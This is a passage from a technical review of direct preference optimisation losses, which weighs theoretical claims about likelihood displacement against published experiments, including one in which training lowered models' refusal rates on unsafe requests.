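CHES put the five groups in the right order for each model. A random ordering would be right for a single model once in 120 attempts. Preferred answers in the highest-scoring groups lost a lot of probability, and those in the lowest-scoring groups gained. The other two measures failed, since preferred answers gained probability in almost every group they picked out, and the few losses were minor. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a data set of human preferences, and with IPO as the loss.

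Few theorems about preference losses have passed a test this direct. This theory did partly because its prediction depends only on the pair and the starting model, both of which the developer has. The prediction involves no unknown reward or coverage coefficient and doesn't require training to reach an optimum, and the developer can measure the outcome without a judge. Coverage bounds and convergence proofs don't fully meet any of these conditions.

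The test also suited the theory, because a group of 512 pairs in batches of 32 allows only 16 updates, and a formula for the initial rate of change should work best early in training. Each training run used only one group, so the experiment does not show how well CHES ranks pairs when a model trains on all of them together.

Length is the more serious worry, because this experiment used the unnormalised version of CHES. A longer rejected answer may really cause displacement, since its gradient sums contributions from more tokens. But then counting tokens might rank the groups nearly as well as CHES, and the experiment did not compare CHES with length difference.

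### Rival accounts of the dynamics

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, trace the falling probabilities to the DPO loss itself. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that the derivative for the rejected answer is larger by a factor of π⁺/π⁻. If the preferred answer has probability 0.1 and the rejected answer 0.001, it is 100 times as large. They argue that as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, training reduces to suppressing that answer. The preferred answer's probability then tends to fall too, because the two answers share many tokens, and the lost probability scatters over answers outside the data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the rejected answer comes to dominate the optimisation.

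The imbalance comes from the choice of variable. Gradient descent changes parameters, and the DPO loss depends on them through log-probabilities. Its derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are −βσ(−βm) for the preferred answer and +βσ(−βm) for the rejected one. These are always equal in size and shrink as the margin m grows. The rest of the argument is that the answers share tokens, so their probabilities fall together. This again relies on the gradients being similar, which Yan and colleagues assert at this step without deriving it.

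Their toy experiment is more informative. They trained a three-layer network on four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the data. The preferred answers gained probability at first and lost it later, while the probability of the unseen answers rose. A theory of instantaneous rates cannot predict when such changes happen unless someone recalculates the rates throughout training.

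Yan and colleagues also expect less displacement when the model being trained wrote both answers, because the rejected answer then starts with a higher probability and takes longer to vanish. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, however, preferred answers written by the model itself lost a great deal of probability, while those from other models gained probability. The similarity between the two answers is evidently a better predictor of displacement than their source.

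In their 2025 study of sampling quality, Kim and colleagues suggest that interactions between training pairs may cause displacement. Training on one pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of others close to it in meaning. With many pairs, updates from one pair also changed the probabilities of related answers in other pairs, an effect they call semantic spillover.

This complements the theory of Razin and colleagues, who derive such an effect for one-token answers. Suppose one prompt's preferred answer is "Yes" and a pair elsewhere in the data prefers "Paris" to "London". If the hidden states of the two prompts have a positive inner product, training on the second pair pushes the probability of "Yes" down whenever the model currently gives "Paris" a higher probability than "London" as an answer to the first prompt. In their checks on one set of prompts, these inner products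 were always positive. CHES omits this effect because it scores each pair alone.

*ECHO* (2026) proposes a different kind of accumulation, in which training adds a shared offset to the final hidden state, and the offset grows until the model's text collapses. An offset u adds W_z·u to the logit of every token z, whatever the prompt. If this causes most of the damage in long runs, a score computed once before training will not predict that damage.

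### Refusals that become less common

Razin and colleagues studied refusals of unsafe requests because catastrophic displacement would be easy to tell from the benign kind there. They had each model write two answers to each of about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests. They ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals.

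Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, as already described. The drop was similar on held-out prompts. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. Before training, Llama declined in two slightly different wordings, one of which became the preferred answer, but after training it wrote the email.

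Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred answers in training.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled answers from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
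| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

Filtering produced more refusals than the supervised term did, even though the supervised term raised the preferred answers' probability and filtering did not. With filtering, their log-probability still fell by 27.7, which divides the probability by about a trillion. So in the experiment designed to show that displacement is dangerous, the size of the displacement did not predict which remedy would work best.

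A model can refuse a request in many ways, so it can move from one wording to another and still refuse. Suppose the preferred answer is a refusal. If the rejected answer is also a refusal, training moves the model away from something the two share. If the rejected answer complies, training separates refusing from complying, and the probability lost by the preferred answer can go to other refusals. The preferred answer's log-probability falls in both cases, but the first kind of displacement is catastrophic and the second is benign.

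Developers cannot use the theory to tell them apart in advance. One of its theorems gives the rate of change for any specified answer, but a developer would have to know which answers to check. Razin and colleagues say it is difficult to describe in general which kinds of answer will gain probability. CHES predicts how much probability the preferred answer will lose, but not which answers will gain it.

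It is also unclear how much CHES contributes to the remedy. Five percent of the data is about 18 pairs, so the filtered model had far less training. Refusals fell again when more than 15% of the pairs were kept. Training on 18 random pairs would show how much of the benefit comes from training less, though less training alone would not explain a rise in refusals. The data also came with labels for refusal and compliance. Pairs with one answer of each kind tended to have low CHES scores, and training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, lowered refusal rates. Using the labels to keep only the mixed pairs might therefore work as well as using CHES.

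### Filtering by CHES for general quality

Razin and colleagues suspected that displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction following, and they left open whether filtering would help there. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used filtering as a baseline to compare with their own method, on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B.

| Pairs kept | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted |
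|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary DPO) | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| 90%, by CHES | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| 50%, by CHES | 6.2% | 11.9% |

Removing high-scoring pairs made the model worse, and removing more made it worse still. The standard error for ordinary DPO is about 1.3 points, so the length-adjusted result for 90% could be noise, but the result for 50% probably is not. Scoring the data took about 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, while training on all of it took about 40.

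Pang and colleagues report win rates for these runs, not the probabilities of preferred answers, so their result does not refute the theory. Filtering may have prevented displacement as predicted. It also removed training data, and if they used the score without length normalisation, it would have removed mostly pairs with long rejected answers. But a developer who filtered by CHES to get better answers would not have got them. The result fits the earlier finding that win rates can rise while preferred answers lose probability.

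"Similar" is also ambiguous here, because two equally good answers can have little in common, while a single wrong digit can make one of two nearly identical answers worse. Pang and colleagues measured the difficulty of a pair by the gap between its answers' quality ratings, and found that pairs with close ratings tended to have embeddings further apart. When they trained on 5,000 pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, DPO did worst on the pairs with the closest ratings, but the cause may not be the problem that CHES detects.

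Predicting displacement may be most useful in mathematics. Chen and colleagues note that DPO tends to hurt performance on reasoning tasks and argue that any displacement does harm when a problem has only a few correct responses. But a correct solution can be worded in many ways, so some of the lost probability may go to answers that are just as good.

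## Loss functions designed to resist displacement

Some researchers try to prevent displacement by changing the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with another measure of distance from the reference model and states two conditions that the new measure should meet.

### Two conditions on the penalty

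An f-divergence measures distance through the ratio z = π(y)/π_ref(y):

D_f = Σ π_ref(y) · f(z), with f(1) = 0

The function f is called the generator, and f(z) = z log z gives the KL divergence. With D_f as the penalty in the RLHF objective, the same steps as for χPO give a reward gap of β[f′(z⁺) − f′(z⁻)], so the loss on a pair is

−log σ(β[f′(z⁺) − f′(z⁻)])

For KL, f′(z) is log z + 1, and the constant cancels, which leaves the DPO loss. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2024) had already derived such losses for a class of convex generators, and Pipano and colleagues show that f need not be convex.

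The derivation fails if the optimum gives an answer zero probability, as can happen with a χ² penalty alone. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.3 and β is 0.1. The optimum gives the worse answer zero probability, so the ratios of the answers' probabilities to those under the reference model are 2 and 0, and the formula gives a reward gap of 0.2 instead of 0.3. Pipano and colleagues prove that, for a smooth f whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation holds if and only if that limit is minus infinity. In that case, giving a tiny probability to an answer that had none always improves the objective, so the optimum gives every answer a positive probability.

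Their other condition is that f must reach its minimum at some z ≥ 1 for the loss to resist displacement. Solving f′(z) = 0 gives the location of that minimum.

| Penalty | f(z) | f′(z) | Limit of f′ at zero | Lowest point of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | z log z | log z + 1 | −∞ | 1/e, about 0.37 |
| χPO | ½(z − 1)² + z log z | z + log z | −∞ | About 0.57 |
| χ² alone | ½(z − 1)² | z − 1 | −1 | 1 |
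| SquaredPO | ½(log z)² | (log z)/z | −∞ | 1 |

SquaredPO is the new method that Pipano and colleagues propose, and the only one in the table that meets both conditions.

### A penalty on the compared answers alone

The condition on the lowest point comes from a weaker optimisation problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers that appear in the data. Repeating the derivation for two such answers gives the same reward gap, and therefore the same loss. But the weaker problem lets probability move to unseen answers without penalty.

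Suppose f has its minimum at c, where c is at most 1, and some unseen answer has a reward at least as high as that of every compared answer. Pipano and colleagues consider the second assumption mild because nearly all possible answers are unseen. Under these assumptions, every optimum of the weaker problem gives each compared answer at most c times its reference probability. If a compared answer had more, moving the excess to the best unseen answer would shrink the penalty without lowering the average reward. Even the preferred answer therefore loses at least 63% of its reference probability under KL and at least 43% under χPO. Under SquaredPO, the bound allows it to keep all of its reference probability.

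We can infer very little from these optima about where training ends up. The loss depends only on the compared answers, so it can't be used to tell the weaker problem from the original one, and the paper doesn't show that gradient descent moves towards the weaker problem's solution.

The condition also depends on which generator is used, and the same divergence has many. Adding a multiple of z − 1 to f leaves D_f unchanged, since both models' probabilities sum to 1. It adds a constant to f′, which cancels in the loss, but it moves the lowest point of f. For example, f(z) = z log z − z + 1 also gives the KL divergence and the DPO loss, but its lowest point is at 1, so DPO meets both conditions with this generator. Adding z − 1 to SquaredPO's generator moves its lowest point to 0.57, the same as χPO's.

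In the earlier A/B/C example, the reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose A and C have the same reward, B's is 0.11 lower, and β is 0.1. With z log z as the generator, the weaker problem's optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. With z log z − z + 1, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.13 and 0.47. The margin between A and B is ln 3 in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same, even though A's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.15 with the first generator and doesn't change with the second.

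Pipano and colleagues say their condition is necessary for resisting displacement but acknowledge that they have not shown it is sufficient. As a test of a loss, it is not necessary either, because DPO passes or fails it depending on how one writes the KL divergence.

### What the SquaredPO loss rewards

SquaredPO's implicit reward is β(log z)/z. One can read this as DPO's reward with β divided by z, so the coefficient grows as an answer loses probability. Pipano and colleagues expect this growth to counteract displacement.

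The reward peaks when z equals e, about 2.7, and declines beyond that. Once a preferred answer is 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, making it still more likely raises the loss. Over a 50-token summary, that is an increase of only 2% per token. Because of the peak, different ratios can also have the same reward, as 2 and 4 do. A model with the right reward gaps is therefore not necessarily an optimum of the penalised objective, a problem that DPO does not have.

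Since raising the preferred answer's probability reduces the loss so little, SquaredPO reduces it mainly by lowering the rejected answer's probability. At β = 0.01, if the preferred answer's log-probability stays fixed, the rejected answer's has to fall by only 3.9 for SquaredPO to predict a label with 88% confidence. DPO needs a margin of 200 for the same confidence.

The SquaredPO loss does not favour models that avoid displacement. In the A/B/C example at β = 0.1, it is 0.614 for the model in which A gains probability and about 0.00001 for the one in which A's probability collapses. DPO gives both models the same loss, and χPO gives the second a higher loss. Under SquaredPO, the same margin produces a larger reward gap when both answers are unlikely, because each log-ratio is divided by a smaller z. If SquaredPO limits displacement in practice, the reason must be how training proceeds.

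### SquaredPO over four epochs

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries for four epochs, using LoRA, which trains only small adapters. All three methods used β = 0.01 and the same learning rate. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries of 512 held-out posts with those of the starting model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
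| 1 | 50.8% ± 0.7 | 51.2% ± 0.8 | 51.8% ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6% ± 1.1 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 45.0% ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0% ± 0.7 | 48.3% ± 1.1 | 34.7% ± 1.3 |

DPO deteriorated badly, χPO lost about 3 points and SquaredPO did not decline. The χPO result also supports Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that χPO deteriorates less than DPO during long training. But no method ever produced summaries clearly better than the starting model's. The experiment therefore shows that SquaredPO avoids damage, but not that it can substantially improve a model.

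Scores on general benchmarks after one epoch were nearly identical. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates were 29.2% for SquaredPO, 29.3% for χPO and 29.6% for DPO. The experiments used standard DPO settings, and Pipano and colleagues point out that tuning them for SquaredPO might improve its results.

They also measured displacement directly, using all 92,900 preferred summaries in the training data. These summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme drops disappeared. The difference grew with further training. They do not report these measurements for χPO, which their theory places between the two.

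Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first epoch, the next table shows the share that kept losing it. The Qwen model has 0.5 billion parameters.

| Fell in every epoch up to | Llama, TL;DR: DPO | Llama, TL;DR: SquaredPO | Qwen2, UltraFeedback: DPO | Qwen2, UltraFeedback: SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 2 | 99.99% | 10.91% | 93.72% | 25.56% |
| Epoch 3 | 99.74% | 9.38% | 39.99% | 6.24% |
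| Epoch 4 | 99.63% | 4.21% | 35.57% | 1.64% |

When Llama was trained with SquaredPO, only 10.91% of these answers lost probability again in the second epoch, so most regained at least some. If the model had stopped learning and drifted at random, about half would have fallen again. This is consistent with SquaredPO pulling fallen answers back, though the percentages don't measure how far they recovered.

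SquaredPO's advantage may also come from its updates shrinking early. At β = 0.01, once a rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 5.5 and the preferred answer's has not moved, SquaredPO's push on the rejected answer is less than 1% of DPO's. A DPO run with a much larger β would also slow down early. Without such a run, or a comparison at equal KL divergence, we can't tell whether the particular form of SquaredPO's loss matters. Pipano and colleagues list other limitations, including that they used LoRA throughout and tested quality on only one model and training set.

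### The balance between the two updates

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) provides a way to compare these losses during training. A step on any loss that depends on the two answers' log-probabilities moves the parameters in the direction

d⁺ · g⁺ − d⁻ · g⁻

Here g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the log-probabilities, as in Yuan and colleagues' condition, while d⁺ and d⁻ measure how strongly the loss pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. The paper calls this an "incentive-score decomposition". The choice of loss affects only d⁺ and d⁻, because the gradients come from the model and the data.

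Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between g⁺ and g⁻, and suppose it is positive. For a small step, the preferred answer does not lose probability and the rejected answer does not gain any exactly when

ρ · ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖ ≤ d⁺/d⁻ ≤ (1/ρ) · ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖

The paper calls this range the "disentanglement band". Below it, both answers lose probability, and above it, both gain. DPO always has d⁺/d⁻ = 1, which recovers the condition from Yuan and colleagues. In the earlier example, with gradients of lengths 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low.

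Three other remedies raise the ratio d⁺/d⁻. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a number k between 0 and 1:

−log σ(β[log z⁺ − k · log z⁻])

DPO-Positive, proposed in 2024 by Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function when the preferred answer falls below its reference probability. With a coefficient λ, the loss becomes

−log σ(β[log z⁺ − log z⁻ − λ · max(0, −log z⁺)])

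Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, add a penalty outside the logistic function. One version is

−log σ(βm) + λ(log z⁺ + log z⁻)²

The published paper renames the method *C2-DPO*. The table below gives d⁺/d⁻ for a pair in which the preferred answer has fallen to 14% of its reference probability (log z = −2) and the rejected answer to 5% (log z = −3).

| Loss | Push ratio d⁺/d⁻ | Value for this pair |
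|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO-Shift, k = 0.95 | 1/k | 1.05 |
| χPO | (1 + z⁺)/(1 + z⁻) | 1.08 |
| C2-DPO, β = 0.1, λ = 0.0002 | Above 1 when log z⁺ + log z⁻ is negative | 1.09 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 1 | 1 + λ while z⁺ is below 1 | 2 |
| SquaredPO | [(1 − log z⁺)/z⁺] / [(1 − log z⁻)/z⁻] | 0.28 |

SquaredPO moves the ratio the wrong way for this pair because its larger coefficient on fallen answers also applies to the rejected answer, which has fallen further. If the two answers swapped places, so that the preferred one had fallen further, the ratio would be 3.6, and at β = 0.01 the push on the preferred answer would be about 100 times as strong as DPO's. Pairs like that could account for the recoveries Pipano and colleagues observed. For correctly ranked pairs, the band analysis would predict more displacement than under DPO, so the measured reduction probably depends on SquaredPO's updates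 fading early.

### DPO-Shift and its trade-off

The theorem in *DPO-Shift* compares one update on the new loss with one DPO update from the same model. Under the new loss, the average log-probability of preferred answers changes by an extra (1 − k)u₁, and a smoothed measure of ranking accuracy changes by an extra (1 − k)u₂. For each pair, u₁ is a positive multiple of g⁺·g⁻, and u₂ is a positive multiple of g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖². Compared with DPO, weakening the push on the rejected answer therefore raises the preferred answer's probability when the two answers' gradients are similar, but it usually makes the pair harder to rank correctly.

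The formulas are first-order approximations and assume both losses put the same weight on a pair. The weights are equal at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, but not generally afterwards.

The paper checked the signs on held-out UltraFeedback pairs with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model. The term for preferred probability was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the term for ranking accuracy was negative for 81.7%. In training runs, a smaller k gave preferred answers higher probabilities and lowered ranking accuracy, as predicted. With k = 0.99, the probabilities rose visibly while accuracy hardly changed. With k = 1.05, where the theorem predicts extra displacement for most pairs, the model soon produced unreadable text.

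The quantities in the theorem thus moved as predicted, even over a full epoch. But the quality of the model's answers did not rise and fall with the probability of the preferred answers. This table gives scores on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations with answers graded out of 10 by a language model, here GPT-4o.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
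| DPO (k = 1) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| k = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| k = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| k = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| k = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

At k = 0.5, preferred answers kept the most probability, but the scores were well below DPO's. Of the ten fixed values tested, three beat DPO on Llama and none did on Qwen. Gradually changing k during training sometimes helped, and the best score on Qwen was 7.04. But the theorem does not determine which schedule to use, and choosing the best of 16 settings exaggerates the benefit.

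The paper also reports a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out preferred answers with k = 0.95, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so this again measures displacement, not quality. DPO-Shift also won most direct comparisons with DPO when k was close to 1, but the judge in those comparisons saw the preferred answer from the data and was told to reward closeness to it, which favours a method that keeps that answer likely.

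### Penalties on lost probability

Asadi and colleagues trace displacement to the fact that DPO fits two probabilities with one equation for their ratio. They add another equation:

φ(π(y⁺)) + φ(π(y⁻)) = φ(π_ref(y⁺)) + φ(π_ref(y⁻))

φ is any strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function. The two probabilities can then no longer both rise or both fall. The fitted ratio favours the preferred answer more than the reference model did, so the preferred answer must gain probability and the rejected one must lose it. Taking φ as the logarithm gives the squared penalty shown above. If φ is the identity function, the preferred answer can gain at most the probability that the rejected answer had.

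The proof requires the equation to hold exactly, but the experiments only penalise departures from it. With λ = 0.0002, the value used in the experiments, a fall of 10 in both log-probabilities adds 0.08 to the loss on a pair and a fall of 50 adds 2, so the loss only slightly penalises moderate displacement. In DPO-Positive, the penalty is inside the logistic function, so a further fall in the rejected answer's probability can cancel the penalty for a fall in the preferred answer's probability.

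Asadi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback with versions of their method, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge its answers to 200 held-out prompts against those of a DPO-trained model. The logarithmic versions did best, and they also scored higher on MT-Bench than DPO and DPO-Positive. They beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model as well. On Reddit summaries with GPT-J, the gain appeared at higher sampling temperatures.

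The main results measure quality but not the probabilities of preferred answers, so they do not test the proposition or show whether DPO-Positive kept those probabilities up but still produced weaker answers. Asadi and colleagues observe that making preferred answers more likely does not always give the best model, and that the best performance usually comes with higher probabilities for some unseen answers. Their proposition therefore guarantees a change that they do not regard as a reliable sign of quality.

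### Steering training into the band

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* uses its condition to define a method called reward calibration. The method rescales the two pushes so that d⁺/d⁻ equals ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, the centre of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example with gradients of lengths 2 and 3, the ratio becomes 1.5. The initial rate of change goes from −0.8 under DPO to about +1.0 for the preferred answer, and from −4.2 to about −1.5 for the rejected one.

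This always works for a single pair and a tiny step, unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. But real updates combine many pairs and use an optimiser that rescales the gradient. The practical method also estimates gradient lengths from the output layer or the last adapter layers, and smooths those estimates over time. So the guarantee does not cover each pair in an actual run.

The paper tracked the band and the log-probabilities of both answers while training models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. DPO and IPO often fell below the band while both answers lost probability. Contrastive preference optimization, which adds a supervised term, tended towards the upper edge, and both answers gained probability. Calibration kept runs inside the band for longer and usually stopped the preferred answers from losing probability. In a calibrated run on Mistral-7B with the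 supervised term, however, both answers sometimes lost probability together. These measurements support using the band for diagnosis, but it is less useful for forecasting because the gradients needed to calculate it come from the same moment in training as the change it describes.

The effect of calibration on quality is less clear. On Pythia-2.8B, it raised DPO's average over four benchmarks from 26.9 to 28.8, and the calibrated model won 70.6% of comparisons with its baseline on AlpacaEval 2 prompts. It lowered the average for DDRO, a method with separate terms for the two answers, from 29.6 to 28.3. For DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, the gain over six benchmarks was only 0.5 points.

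The largest reported gain from calibrating DPO is on Mistral-7B, where the six-benchmark average rose from 24.3 to 36.4. The untrained model scored 36.1, so most of the gain offsets a drop under ordinary DPO. An evaluation fault would explain that drop more easily than displacement that disappears with further training. After two epochs, ordinary DPO scored 36.8 and calibrated DPO 36.9. The one-epoch DPO model scored near chance on two multiple-choice benchmarks, yet it solved 37.6% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, slightly more than the untrained model. Its scores on three benchmarks also matched those of uncalibrated DDRO to two decimal places, although DDRO solved none of the maths problems.

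## What the theorems contribute to the papers that contain them

Losses without a guarantee help test whether guarantees matter in practice. If a proof goes with better or steadier training, these losses should score lower than DPO and IPO, or fail more easily when the settings change.

### SimPO drops the reference model

In *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen removed the reference model from the loss. Their implicit reward, which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also sets out, is β times the answer's average log-probability per token. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in answer y, the loss on a pair is

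−log σ(β·log π(y⁺)/|y⁺| − β·log π(y⁻)/|y⁻| − γ)

The constant γ is a target margin. It keeps the training signal strong until the preferred answer's reward is well above the rejected one's.

Averaging log-probability over tokens can reverse the order of two answers. A 20-token answer with log-probability −20 is far more probable than a 100-token answer with log-probability −80, but the longer one has the higher average, −0.8 against −1. Averaging also changes the scale of β. *SimPO* reports better results at β = 10 in some settings. For a 200-token answer, this is equivalent to multiplying the summed log-probability by 0.05.

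SimPO's loss does not include the model before training, so DPO's equivalence does not carry over to it. The argument for SimPO is that training should use the same length-averaged likelihood that ranks answers during generation, and the evidence is benchmark scores. The paper's conclusion is that SimPO "consistently outperforms existing approaches across various training setups". Yoon and colleagues, who built ConfPO on SimPO, agree that it improves on DPO, but add that many other variants show no consistent advantage. Other groups found smaller differences between SimPO and DPO. SimPO scored about one point higher than DPO in experiments by Yang and colleagues, and about two points lower in those by Zhu and colleagues.

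### Losses that a language model found by search

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write candidate losses as code instead of deriving a loss. If the code passed basic checks, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with it, scored the model on MT-Bench and showed GPT-4 the score before asking for the next candidate. They tried about 100 losses, all with the settings of an existing DPO recipe, and tested seven of the best on other tasks. The table gives four of these and two DPO models, one they trained themselves and one already public.

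| Loss | MT-Bench, used in the search | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Reddit summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, their own run | 7.888 | 12.8% | 88.3% |
| DPO, public model | 7.810 | 14.7% | – |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 11.4% | 84.7% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.9% | 88.5% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 15.6% | 85.0% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.8% | 87.6% |

DBAQL, the winner of the search, beat DPO by 0.09 points on MT-Bench, about the same as the 0.08-point gap between the two DPO models. It scored below DPO on both other tasks. Across all seven losses, the rank correlation between MT-Bench and the adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score is only 0.14. Lu and colleagues recommend DiscoPOP because it did consistently well, but it only matches the public DPO model on AlpacaEval 2. The search therefore found several losses about as good as DPO, but little evidence of a better one.

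DiscoPOP is the more interesting for breaking the rules. With z = βm and s = σ(z/0.05), its loss is

(1 − s)·log(1 + e^(−z)) + s·e^(−z)

Tang and colleagues require a loss to be convex and to slope downward at zero. This loss is not convex, and its slope at z = 0 is about +0.78, so the first update moves each pair's margin below zero, in favour of the rejected answer. Training pushes a pair the wrong way whenever its margin lies between the loss's local minimum near z = −0.12 and its peak near z = 0.07.

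At β = 0.05, the value used in the search, that range covers margins from −2.4 to 1.4. The log-probability of a whole answer easily shifts by more than this, so updates from other pairs can move a pair out of the range. At β = 0.01, the range runs from −12 to 7. When Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews at that setting, it kept writing mostly negative ones, and they suspect that training was stuck in the local minimum. At β = 2.5 and above, the loss spiked and the model collapsed. Lu and colleagues had noticed the odd gradient at the start of training and thought it might help by acting as a curriculum. The benchmarks at β = 0.05 did not reveal the failure, but differentiating the loss once would have.

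PADLL is the DPO loss multiplied by 0.9 for pairs in the right order and by 0.45 for pairs in the wrong order. As a pair moves into the right order, its loss jumps from 0.31 to 0.62. The jump doesn't affect the gradients used in training, so in effect the method gives misranked pairs half the weight of correctly ranked ones. No convergence theorem for smooth losses applies to PADLL, but it had the highest unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of all the losses tested, 14.1%.

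### Eight losses with separate tuning

A new method often gets more tuning than its baselines. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that advantage in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight losses, starting from the same fine-tuned models and trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined supervised and preference training in one stage and had no β, so the researchers separated the stages and added β. On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4, far more than the remaining differences between the tuned losses.

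| Loss | What it scores | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Reddit summaries, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Difference between the answers | 19.0% | 91.2% |
| IPO | Difference | 19.1% | 91.4% |
| SimPO | Difference | 21.5% | 91.6% |
| ORPO | Difference | 20.9% | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | Each answer separately | 17.3% | 92.6% |
| NCA | Each separately | 15.1% | 91.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Each separately | 15.2% | 91.4% |
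| ASFT | Each separately | 13.5% | 87.2% |

Every loss brought a large gain. Before preference training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.6% on Arena-Hard, and the 3-billion-parameter model won 35.6% of the summary comparisons.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, the other methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO". The summaries support this, but SimPO led on Arena-Hard with both Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, reaching 22.3% with Mistral. DPO and IPO have theorems that link their optimum to a KL-penalised objective. SimPO has no reference model, and ORPO's odds-ratio score does not come directly from a reinforcement learning objective. On Arena-Hard with Llama 8B, the two losses with these theorems averaged about 19% and the two without them about 21%. Each score has a margin of error of around 2 points, so this difference doesn't show that the losses without guarantees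 are better. But the results give a developer no reason to expect a loss to score higher because it has a proof.

The losses did separate by whether they score the difference between two answers or each answer on its own. On Arena-Hard, all four difference-based losses beat all four others. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and this division gave the widest gap on every metric for this model, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Mistral 7B showed the same separation, but the results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

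This ordering fits poorly with some of the theory. A difference-based loss does not change when both answers lose probability together, which is a defect according to the null-space argument. Losses that score answers separately do respond to such a shift, so they determine more about the model, yet they did worse. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that these losses waste capacity on moving all of a prompt's scores up or down, which does not improve the ranking. By their account, the waste matters only for tasks of intermediate difficulty, because an easy task leaves capacity to spare and a very hard one leaves too little for the shift to happen at all.

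There is slightly more evidence that losses with guarantees train more steadily. When the starting model had seen only 1–5% of the usual fine-tuning data, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses. SimPO also fell much further than DPO when Zhu and colleagues trained both to convergence. But DPO and IPO also both use a reference model, which is the likelier cause because it restrains training with or without a theorem. Separating the two effects would require testing many more losses, tuned by people who didn't invent them.

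### Mathematics that impresses

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt argue that some papers use mathematics to look deep instead of to clarify. They call this "mathiness", a term from the economist Paul Romer for writing that mixes words and symbols but leaves "ample room for slippage" between the informal claim and the formal one. Lipton recalls an experienced postdoc telling him early in his doctorate that a paper needed more equations. The postdoc did not approve of the system, but equations tend to convince reviewers even when they are hard to follow. Steinhardt admits that a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" in one of his papers had little bearing on its algorithm.

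Among other evidence that the habit is widespread, they cite the paper that introduced Adam, now a standard optimiser. That paper included a convergence theorem for convex problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Adam's success did not depend on the theorem. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the essay in a 2019 blog post. The bibliography of *pAI/MSc* (2026) describes the post as being about hype, "provably" language and papers that resemble advertisements. Both PEPO's paper and the 2024 paper by Zhihan Liu and colleagues have "provably" in their titles.

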